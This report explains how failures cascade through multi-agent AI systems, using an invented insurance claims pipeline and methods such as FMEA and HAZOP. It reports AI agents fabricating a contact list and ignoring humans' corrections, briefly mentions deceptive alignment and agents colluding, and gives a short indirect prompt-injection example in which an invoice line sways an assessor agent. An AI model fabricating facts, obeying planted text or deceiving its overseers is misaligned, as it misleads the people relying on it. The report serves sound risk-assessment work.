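# Assessing cascading failures and risk propagation in AI systems

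## Cascading failure and the parts of an AI system

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts, one after another. Engineers know the pattern from power grids, aircraft and nuclear plants. It matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system in use usually connects a model to databases, software tools, stored memory, other models and human reviewers, and each of these works on what the others pass to it.

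A small mistake in one part of an AI system can spread to others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting program misreads a bar chart and turns 10,500 units into 105,000. The purchasing program then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for rush delivery. A test of the purchasing program alone would have found no fault, because its arithmetic is correct. The basic difficulty in assessing cascades is that the damage appears in a different part of the system from its cause.

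### A claims pipeline

A fictional insurer settles small claims automatically. Five components handle each claim in turn, and the insurer has tested each one separately. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Component | What it does | Result in its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction model | Reads the claim documents and fills in a record: policy number, date of incident, amount | Misreads 20 claims in 1,000 |
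| Policy lookup | Fetches the customer's policy from a database | Returns the wrong policy for 10 claims in 1,000 |
| Assessor agent | Applies the policy to the record and decides what to pay | Errs on 10 claims in 1,000 |
| Reviewer agent | Checks the decision and stops claims that look wrong | Misses 10% of the errors that reach it |
| Payment tool | Pays whatever the reviewer lets through | Pays as instructed |

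Every result meets the insurer's pass mark. We call this system the claims pipeline. Real insurers run comparable systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions Allianz's Nemo, which assesses and resolves simple claims within fixed procedures.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account. It treats a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is a smaller system that can be divided further until the analyst has no interest in more detail. In an AI system, a component is any part that takes an input and passes on an output, such as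 a database lookup or a person who approves payments. A component's service is what it delivers to its user, who may be a person or the next component.

A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

Suppose the extraction model confuses some handwritten 1s with 7s. This weakness is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as customers type their forms. When a handwritten claim for $150 arrives, the model records $750, and the record is now in error. When the model passes the record on, the error crosses the component's boundary and the model has failed. That failure is an external fault for the assessor agent, which receives the record. It produces an error in the assessor's processing, then a wrong decision, which is a fault for the next component. In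 the terms Laprie uses in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns an error into a failure, and causation turns one component's failure into the next one's fault.

Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures, because a second source supplies the right value, a later step overwrites the wrong one, or nothing uses it. For example, if the extraction model garbles a customer's telephone number, the payment is still correct. An external fault also does harm only where the receiving component has a vulnerability. The assessor's vulnerability is that it accepts the amount in the record without checking it. An engineer can therefore reduce the risk of the same cascade by making the sender fail less or the receiver check more.

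It also matters whether anything signals the failure. A lookup that returns "no policy found" signals its failure, whereas one that returns the policy of another customer with the same surname fails silently. Language models are prone to silent failures because their wrong answers usually have the same form and fluency as their right ones. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report adds that a model typically accepts flawed input where a human colleague might query it. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment by Barrak, summarised in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan in the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

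### Cascades, common causes and emergent failures

Two components of the claims pipeline may fail on the same claim without either failure causing the other. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a car safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes cascading failures from common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another element to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause directly causes two or more elements to fail.

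When the $750 record leads the assessor to a wrong decision, the failure is a cascade. If the reviewer agent reads the original form itself, but runs on the same base model as the extraction model and also misreads the 1 as a 7, the two misreadings are a common-cause failure. The distinction determines which safeguard, meaning any measure that prevents a failure or limits its effects, will work. Checking the record between the extraction model and the assessor may stop the cascade, but it does not prevent the reviewer's misreading. To prevent that, the insurer would need a reviewer that differs from the extraction model in the relevant way.

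ISO calls a common-cause failure a common-mode failure when the elements fail in the same manner. It gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors that treats a difference of 5 °C or more between them as a fault. If both sensors go wrong in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system detects no fault. The insurer can likewise miss an error if the extraction model and the reviewer both make it and therefore agree.

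Real incidents can be harder to classify. In mid-2025, four AI agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. According to Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was no list. The incident began as a cascade, but a file that all the agents could see sustained the false belief. A shared base model cannot be the whole explanation, since the agents came from different companies.

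In a third kind of failure, called emergent failure, every component does what its specification requires and the system still goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has collected many cases from outside AI. The best known is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. Those sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software was also running earlier than planned, because its developers wanted to spread the processor's load. It registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Another case occurred on car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft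 device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to clear the decks. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson, 2019) calls such events component interaction accidents and distinguishes them from accidents in which a component breaks.

The claims pipeline could easily overpay a claim even when every component meets its specification. Suppose the policy lookup is specified to return the policy in force at the time of the lookup, and the assessor is specified to apply the policy it receives. A customer has an accident in May, renews with higher cover in June and claims in July. The lookup returns the June policy, the assessor applies it correctly, the reviewer confirms that the decision follows from the policy, and the insurer overpays. This claim is not among the 10 in 1,000 for which the lookup returned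 a wrong policy, because the June policy was correct under the lookup's specification.

It is debatable whether "no component failed" is the best description. Avižienis and colleagues hold that a service can comply with its written specification and still fail its user, in which case the fault is in the specification. On that view, whoever wrote the lookup's requirements made an ordinary mistake. The dispute is partly about words, and both sides would agree that a test based on the specification will pass. But not every case can be traced to one bad requirement. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes a slow drift among agents that adapt to one another in a shared environment, with no first error to find. For example, an assessor and a reviewer that both draw on past decisions might treat "minor damage" more and more generously over some months, with each step looking reasonable compared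 with the last.

### Agents and the links between them

Two of the five components in the pipeline are agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new input. For example, the assessor might look up the excess on a policy, find that the claim lacks a repair invoice, request one and read it before deciding. The extraction model is a component but not an agent, because it makes a single pass over the documents instead of running in a loop.

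Because of the loop, an agent that notices an odd result may try another route and repair its own mistake. But if a wrong result looks normal, the agent carries it into the next plan and every later one. The loop also means that an assessor cannot list in advance exactly which steps the agent will take, whereas a fixed program's steps are in its code.

A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect each other's knowledge or actions. The link between them may be a message, a call to another program or, as in the AI Village, a shared file. A handoff occurs when work or information passes along a link. The pattern of links is the system's topology, and most of the cases below involve one of three simple forms.

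In a chain, each component passes its output to the next, as in the claims pipeline. In a star, a central agent splits up the task, hands the pieces to specialists and assembles their results. In a mesh, every component can reach every other. Chains and stars of *n* components both have *n* − 1 links, while a full mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With five components, that is 4 links compared with 10, and with twenty, 19 compared with 190.

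An error in a chain can affect everything downstream of it but nothing upstream. In a star, the hub is the weak point. If it divides the task badly, every specialist works on the wrong piece, and Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that the specialists generally cannot see the whole task and so cannot notice the mistake. A mesh gives agents more chances to correct one another, for instance by voting, but it also gives a wrong belief more paths to spread and come back looking like independent confirmation. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

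Most organisations do not yet run full meshes. For the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare inside companies in mid-2026, with coding tools the main exception. Customer-facing systems that combined several agents usually passed work from stage to stage, often with only one agent active at a time. The sample was small and informal, and the field is changing fast, but the findings suggest that simple chains of agents deserve attention first.

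### Hazard and risk

A failure inside the pipeline does not always cause harm. Safety engineers therefore distinguish a failure from a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The plant's designers can control the release, but not whether the wind carries the material towards the town. In the claims pipeline, one hazard is an approved payment that exceeds the customer's cover. The insurer loses money if the payment goes out and the customer does not return it.

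Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Four wrong payments of $50 and one of $50,000 are different risks, even if the same misread digit lies behind all five. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a sense of its own, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, which need not involve a cascade.)

Organisations usually manage risk in a fixed order of steps, for which ISO 31000 is a general standard. First they identify what could go wrong. Then they analyse each possibility, estimating its likelihood and consequences. Next they evaluate the risk, deciding whether they can accept it as it stands. If they cannot, they treat it by adding a safeguard, changing the design or dropping the use. Once the system is running, they monitor it to check whether the estimates were right and the safeguards still work. AI researchers often use "evaluation"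 to mean a technical test of a model, which belongs to the analysis step here.

### What the component tests leave open

Adding the claims pipeline's 20, 10 and 10 errors and assuming the reviewer misses a tenth of them gives a quick estimate of about four wrong payments per 1,000 claims. This estimate is reliable only if the parts can be studied separately and the results then combined. Leveson and Thomas give four conditions for doing so: the parts operate independently, each behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and examining their interactions in pairs is enough. The pipeline may violate all four.

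The first assumption, independence, fails if the reviewer checks the assessor's decision only against the extracted record, because a misread amount then appears in both. All 20 misread claims may pass, rather than the two estimated in the quick answer. The reviewer's 10% miss rate was accurate for the errors in its test, but the live errors are of a different kind.

The assessor's figure of 10 errors in 1,000 has a similar weakness, because it came from a test with correct records and the right policies. In service, up to 30 claims in 1,000 reach the assessor with a bad record or the wrong policy, and the test didn't measure how it handles those. It might flag some of them, which would make the quick answer too pessimistic, or it might compute a plausible but wrong payment from each.

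Feedback can also change the chance that an error gets through. Suppose the reviewer returns a rejected claim to the assessor, which revises its decision and resubmits it. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing an error at each look, independent of earlier looks, the chance that an error which remains after every revision gets through within three looks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance is higher than 10% because the design gives the reviewer more opportunities to miss the error, even though the reviewer is no less accurate at each look.

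A joint test of the lookup and the assessor would reveal the June renewal problem only if one of the test claims happened to span a renewal date.

Reid and colleagues (2026) conclude that an organisation has to test the assembled system, in the configuration it will use and over many rounds of interaction. This is expensive because the number of possible states grows steeply with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes on different runs. A single run without failures is therefore weak evidence that the system is reliable. An insurer with a limited budget needs to know which components pass output to which others so that it can choose which combinations to test.

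## Mapping components and the routes by which faults travel

A dependency map is a diagram or table of a system's components, the links between them and what each component relies on. Assessors draw it up early because they can't test links they haven't noticed.

The assessor first makes an inventory of the system's components. It lists each model with its supplier, version and prompt, along with the tools, data sources and memory. It also records each component's permissions and any outside firm that can change a component without asking. The assessor then maps the links between components, noting what crosses each link, in what form, and whether the receiver also gets the evidence behind it. Design documents are an unreliable guide to these links because people add more after launch. It is safer to follow a few real cases through the logs and ask who else reads each output.

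Long before there were language-model agents, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. They also argued that "changing anything changes everything", because a trained model blends its inputs, so altering one can change the influence of all the rest. This principle is too strong for a pipeline of separate components, where many changes stay local, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend retesting any agent that receives a software update. A map shows the assessor which of the agent's neighbours also need retesting.

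### Bills of materials

Part of the inventory may already exist. A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a program, and security teams use it to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed voluntary minimum elements for an AI version. They cover the overall system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance, plus details of the list itself. One entry describes how data flows between components, including the protocols agents use to communicate, which brings the list fairly close to a dependency map. But the list has no separate entry for prompts, agent memory or permissions. The group considered an entry for a system's autonomy but decided against it for now.

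OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, which explains a widely used inventory format, focuses on a single model's architecture, training data, tests and intended use. Details of how agents use the model are optional.

These omissions matter for cascades. Two insurers could publish identical lists even if one requires a person to approve every payment and the other lets an agent pay on its own. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, argue that the missing question is "what is the system allowed to do?" Their proposed record adds autonomy, tool permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps and delegation. They scored the existing kinds of list at between 1 and 2 out of 16 capabilities, and their own at 14. Because they chose the capabilities and did the scoring themselves, their record was likely to rank first, but the G7 list does have the gap they describe.

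A second, more useful test involved 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, such as removing an approval step or widening a permission. The software identified every change correctly. But it compares only what the records declare, so it would miss a permission that an engineer widened in the live system without updating the record.

Version numbers have a similar weakness. Anyone can compute a fingerprint of a model's public weights, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that operators of closed models cannot. They depend on the provider to tell them whether the model has changed since they tested it.

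### Data-flow diagrams

Security teams may also have mapped the links between components as part of threat modelling, the practice of searching a design for ways to attack it. Threat modelling often starts from a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The analyst then goes through these elements with a checklist. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and gaining unauthorised privileges.

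*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI-oriented threat-modeling methods on a small firm's system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. The system was modest but still had 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 flows. The three methods found different threats, and all gave limited help with risks from suppliers and from the people who use the system. The analysis covered only the steps that use language models and the flows directly in and out of them. That scope is reasonable for finding attacks on a model, but it leaves out the parts further downstream, where a cascade does most of its damage.

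Another common shortcut is to trust whatever happens inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight trust zones, treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. But an honest mistake can spread without an attacker and without crossing a boundary. In the claims pipeline, the misread $750 passes between the extraction model and the assessor, and both would probably be in the same zone. Someone assessing cascades can reuse the zone diagram but has to consider what happens if the content of any flow is wrong.

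### A map of the claims pipeline

The table below maps the invented insurer's system. M and N stand for two base models from different suppliers.

| Component | Relies on | Receives | Passes on | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction model | Model M; extraction prompt | Claim documents from the customer | Policy number to the lookup; full record to the assessor | Nothing else |
| Policy lookup | Policy database | Policy number | Policy in force today, to the assessor | Nothing else |
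| Assessor agent | Model N; payment rules in its prompt | Record; policy; similar past claims; extra documents it requests | Decision, with the record and policy behind it, to the reviewer | Can write to the customer |
| Reviewer agent | Model M; review prompt | Decision, record and policy; similar past claims | Approvals to the payment tool; rejections to the assessor | Can add to the decision archive |
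| Payment tool | Bank's interface; insurer's credentials | Approved amount | Payment to the customer | Moves money |
| Decision archive | Shared storage | Approved claims from the reviewer | Similar past claims to both agents | Nothing else |

The insurer's original list had five components in a chain, and so four links. The map has six links among those five, because the record also goes straight to the assessor and the reviewer can send a claim back. It also includes a sixth component, the archive, which nobody had thought to test. The customer's original form goes no further than the extraction model, so every later component depends on what that model wrote down.

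### A wrong output accepted as a premise

Faults spread most directly when one component produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as correct. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how far such errors travel. A planner, an executor and a critic worked in turn on 673 multiple-choice questions, using eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because every question had a known answer, Barrak could see where errors arose and whether a later stage corrected them or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

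The eight arrangements each answered the 263 exam questions in AGIEval, for a total of 2,104 runs. The planner's answer was wrong in 377 runs and the final answer in 228. At least 198 of those 228 had been wrong from the first step. Overall, the later stages reduced the number of wrong answers by about two-fifths, which is more than the published repair rates of 1% to 10% suggest. Those rates are shares of all the questions, including the many that needed no repair.

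There is little reason to expect the same rate of repair in the claims pipeline, because the assessor never sees the original form, whereas each of Barrak's agents saw the original question and could solve it afresh. Repair also depended heavily on which models came next. When GPT-4o filled all three roles, 60 of the 263 final answers were wrong, compared with 24 when Claude and Gemini followed it.

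A message can also be correct and still mislead. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent manages a city's power grid during an outage and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout. Testing the first agent's output would not have revealed the problem.

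### False records in shared memory

A false statement in a message reaches its recipient once, but one in a shared file or an agent's memory remains available to every later reader, possibly long after the run that produced it. The AI Village's phantom contact list is the best-documented case. According to the *Season 2 Recap* from AI Digest, which runs the experiment, o3 had already made up a budget and a phone before it invented the list of 93 people. The other agents tended to accept such claims without question and write them into their own memories.

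The agents searching for the list eventually produced substitutes for it. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much the same and added three venues. The project's timeline, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, includes a staff member's message about the related false belief that the agents had lost responses to their signup form. The staff member wrote that one agent had probably hallucinated this "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

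True information did not always spread so well. Gemini made good artwork for the event and e-mailed an image to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest has not worked out why some items enter the agents' collective memory and others do not, so announcing a correction may not fix a false record.

Summaries make the problem worse. An agent that works for weeks cannot keep its whole history in context, so it condenses its notes repeatedly. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents often catch a mistake within a session by going back to their action logs. But after enough rounds of summary, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent cannot check it. The map should therefore record who can write to each shared store, who reads it and whether its entries point to their sources. The claims pipeline's archive should keep the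 original form with each decision so that the $750 claim does not look like a sound precedent.

### Authority passed on by delegation

The assessor in the claims pipeline can in effect move money whenever its decision gets past the reviewer, because the payment tool uses the insurer's own credentials to pay whatever the reviewer approves. A list of permissions would not show this, since the assessor has no access to the bank. Anyone who can influence the assessor can move money the same way, including the customer, whose repair invoice the assessor reads directly. Language models sometimes treat text in a document as an instruction, which attackers exploit through indirect prompt injection. A line in the invoice saying that head office has already agreed the amount might be enough to sway the assessor.

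For each component on this route, an assessor needs to record what it can do itself and what it can cause other components to do. Dutta and Moharir include fields for delegation rules and for whose identity accompanies a request. Without that identity, the payment tool cannot distinguish a payment that a manager ordered from one that began with a sentence in an invoice.

A task can also get distorted when one agent delegates it to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private from one another. The failures it lists include changed scope, where the delegate does something other than what the first agent asked, and delegated work that never reaches the final result.

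### Overload and repeated retries

Some failures spread as extra work, with no false content at all. Suppose the insurer's policy database slows down. The lookup tries each query three times before it gives up, the assessor calls the lookup three times, and the workflow software runs a failing claim three times. One claim can then send the database 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 queries at the moment when it is least able to answer them. Each retry rule is sensible by itself, and three different people may have written them. (Models borrowed from power grids, which a later section covers, describe how such overloads spread.)

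Retries are more dangerous when the action changes something. If a bank makes a payment but the confirmation is lost, a payment tool that retries will pay twice unless both requests carry the same reference and the bank rejects duplicates.

Agents add further loops, because a model may try again even when no rule requires it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from live systems that includes runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. The map should give the maximum number of attempts for each link, and the assessor should multiply these numbers along the path.

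### Outputs that return as data

Faults also travel through the archive, but more slowly. The reviewer files approved claims there and both agents consult them, so each lenient decision makes later ones more likely. If the insurer also trains its next extraction model on approved records, the misread 1 becomes a training example labeled as a 7.

The two loops differ in how easily the insurer can undo them. If it deletes a bad precedent from the archive, the agents will stop retrieving it, but a trained model keeps the effect until someone retrains it. Both loops also make the usual accuracy check unreliable. An insurer that compares new decisions with old ones will find good agreement because the old decisions influenced the new ones.

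The loop may also run through the outside world. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a model's predictions, once in use, change the data that come later. If the pipeline pays windscreen claims generously, repair shops may well start sending more.

### What studies of failed runs add

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks working on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts studied about 150 of them and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then labelled the full set, and its agreement with human experts was fairly good (0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The shares below are out of all the failures found.

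| Category | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%); disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

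The labels record what kind of failure occurred, not which failure caused another, so these figures do not measure cascades. Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification together make up less than 10% of the total, but one such lapse can set off others. In one log, an agent that knew the required username format did not tell its supervisor, the supervisor did not ask, and a string of failed logins followed. The models are also old, mostly GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so the proportions may be quite different for current systems.

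The finding most likely to last is that design changes helped even when the model stayed the same. In ChatDev, a software company simulated by agents, the agent playing the product chief sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% gain in task success. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal produced a 15.6% gain.

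Reid and colleagues' 2025 report instead names six failure modes, drawn from the research literature and illustrated with invented cases. Cascading reliability failures (such as the misread sales forecast) and communication failures (such as the "stable" substation) fit the first route above. Two others, monoculture collapse and conformity bias, concern agents that err together or talk each other into agreement, and a later section covers them.

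A map that shows only messages can miss the remaining two. One is deficient theory of mind, in which an agent fails to allow for what others know or will do. In the report's example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders a large quantity, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Demand collapses as the consoles arrive. The stock and pricing agents exchange no messages, and the failure travels through the customers. An assessor can catch such cases by marking any two components that act on the same thing, whether or not they communicate.

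Faults can also arise from mixed motives, when agents pursue separate targets at the organisation's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. If an insurer scored its assessor agent on speed and its reviewer agent on how few claims it sent back, the two could end up approving doubtful payments without any single message looking wrong. The map would need to include what each agent's owner rewards.

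### What structured handoffs can and cannot catch

A structured handoff requires the sender to fill in fixed fields, and ordinary software checks them before the receiver starts work. *Maat* (2026) describes one such system, which checks, among other things, that required fields are present and that names and other entities stay consistent across handoffs. Fewer faults travel by the first route because these checks make some silent failures visible. A claim stops if a date is missing or if the policy number belongs to a different customer from the one on the form. The receiver also has fewer gaps to fill by guessing.

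Barrak compared simple pipelines with ones that used defined roles and a structured handoff. Accuracy rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell slightly in 5 and stayed the same in 2. The largest gain came on a set of programming questions, where the accuracy of three Claude agents working in sequence rose from 61% to 98%.

That gain is weaker evidence for handoffs than it appears. In the structured pipelines, Claude's answers as planner, before any handoff, were already about 96% correct, compared with 54% when the model worked alone. Something else in the pipelines, perhaps the prompts or the required answer format, must have caused most of the gain. The evidence is better on AGIEval, where GPT-4o's first answers were right about 60% of the time and three GPT-4o agents together reached 77%. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer.

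Strict formats also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, running on a small Qwen model. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of its failures came from incorrectly formatted output rather than wrong answers. Stronger models probably make fewer such errors, and a rejected message is at least easy to notice.

A format check cannot detect a false value of the right type. The $750 is a valid amount, the June policy is a real policy, and "stable" could well be a permitted entry in a status field. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats will fix misalignment between agents, because they saw it even among agents that shared a framework and exchanged messages in plain language. The agents failed to infer what information the others needed. The insurer could add a field for evidence, such as an image of the handwritten amount, for the assessor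 to compare with the number. This would help only if the assessor looks at the image and reads the digit correctly.

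## Working forward from each component's faults

An analyst with a map of the system can take one component at a time, suppose it fails in a particular way, and follow the consequences along the links. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A failure mode is a way a component can fail, such as returning the wrong customer's policy. The encyclopedia article *Failure mode and effects analysis* traces the method to reliability engineers who studied military systems in the late 1950s. Carmakers, aerospace firms and hospitals now use it too. SAE International's engineering standard *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* covers any product, process or software at every stage of its life.

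### Filling in the worksheet

A team drawn from different parts of the organisation picks a component and lists its failure modes. For each one, the team writes down the cause, the local effect (what the next component receives) and the effect on the whole system. It then gives three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

- Severity is how bad the final effect would be.
- Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen.
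- Detection is how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, so a high score is bad.

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team chooses safeguards for the rows that worry it most, then rescores those rows as if the safeguards were in place.

Written definitions tie the scores to frequencies. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), for example, occurrence scores cover failures in under 0.01% of cases to over 5%, and detection scores cover a chance of missing the failure from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

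Here are three rows for the claims pipeline, with invented scores.

| Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the system | S × O × D | Safeguard | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction model reads a handwritten 1 as a 7 | Wrong amount in the record | Overpayment; bad precedent in the archive | 4 × 7 × 6 = 168 | A different model rereads the amount; a person settles mismatches | 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 |
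| Payment tool resends a day's payments after losing the bank's confirmation | Duplicate payment orders | Insurer pays hundreds of claims twice | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 | A unique reference on each payment, so that the bank rejects duplicates | 8 × 1 × 7 = 56 |
| Policy lookup returns a namesake's policy | Assessor agent applies the wrong cover | Wrong payment or refusal | 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 | Software compares the policy number with the one on the form | 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 |

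### Why equal numbers can mean different risks

The misread amount and the resent payments both score 168, but the insurer should treat them differently. Resending a day's payments is rare but very expensive, so the insurer should make it impossible before launch. Misread amounts are frequent but each costs little, so the insurer might reasonably start by checking a sample of forms and recovering the overpayments.

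The scores are only ranks, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and that 24 different combinations of scores produce an RPN of 120. They also note that raising one score by a point adds the product of the other two. An extra point of severity therefore adds 21 to the RPN for the resent payments (3 × 7) but 42 to the RPN for the misread amount (7 × 6), although the resent payments are the more serious failure.

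A team can avoid the worst of this by looking at severity first and using the RPN only to compare failures of similar severity. A variant called FMECA (the C stands for criticality) usually ranks failures by severity and probability, which doesn't help when nobody can estimate the probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of deceptive alignment, where training has rewarded a model for tricking its human reviewers, and lists its severity as "catastrophic" and its occurrence as "low but non-zero". Such a failure may justify further study, but its rank is close to arbitrary.

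### HAZOP and its guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what should pass along each link. The chemical industry developed the method in the 1970s for flows through pipes. A team combines an attribute of the flow, such as its amount or timing, with a guide word such as "no", "more", "late" or "other than". Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended. The team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards for each one.

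| Link in the claims pipeline | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup to assessor agent | No | No policy arrives | Agent guesses the cover from similar past claims |
| Extraction model to assessor agent | More | Amount is higher than on the form | Overpayment |
| Policy lookup to assessor agent | Late | Policy began after the accident | Agent applies June's cover to an accident in May |
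| Policy lookup to assessor agent | Other than | Policy belongs to a namesake | Wrong payment or refusal |
| Customer to assessor agent | As well as | Invoice contains an instruction as well as prices | Agent obeys the instruction |

The "late" row catches the June renewal problem. An FMEA could easily miss it, because the lookup meets its specification and so has no failure to list.

This approach produces a large number of questions. The claims pipeline has nine links between components, counting those to and from the archive. Applying seven guide words to four attributes of each link gives 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 combinations, many of them pointless. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can grow quickly and adds that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field, so the results depend heavily on the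 team.

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP's guide words to machine learning. "Less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, became too little data. They tried the method on an underwater vehicle that finds its dock by camera. If no data passed from the camera to the classifier, the vehicle could drift into an unsafe area, and one safeguard against this was a separate acoustic guidance system. Misclassification could also cause a crash, but the team had to examine how the model was made before they could trace misclassification to labelling mistakes and missing data. Because the method's designers did the analysis themselves, it shows that HAZOP can work on such a system but doesn't show that HAZOP finds more than other methods would.

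### Analyses of AI systems

One of the more complete published FMEAs concerns the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that plans radiotherapy automatically. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) divides the planning of one cervical cancer treatment into 30 steps. Three medical physicists found 68 failure modes with 113 causes. Six more physicists, at four centres in South Africa and Botswana, checked that the list suited their clinics. For many algorithm failures, the team could take the occurrence score from tests on about 500 patient scans instead of guessing.

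A programme of automatic and manual checks then lowered the average RPN from 91 to 68 and the highest from 504 to 315, by the team's estimate. The team judged how effective each check would be, and assumed that a very effective check would still miss 20% of the failures it targeted and a somewhat effective one 80%. The score for a physician approving a plan without reviewing it properly stayed at 300, because nothing later in the process was likely to catch the lapse.

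Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, applied FMEA to AI agents in general. The team tested existing agents, reviewed code and threat models, and consulted colleagues and outside developers for the first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), published in April 2025. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes. Ten are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, while the other 17, such as hallucination, also affect other AI systems but matter more in agents. An occurrence score would mean little for agents in general, so the list is most useful as a checklist for teams filling in their own worksheets.

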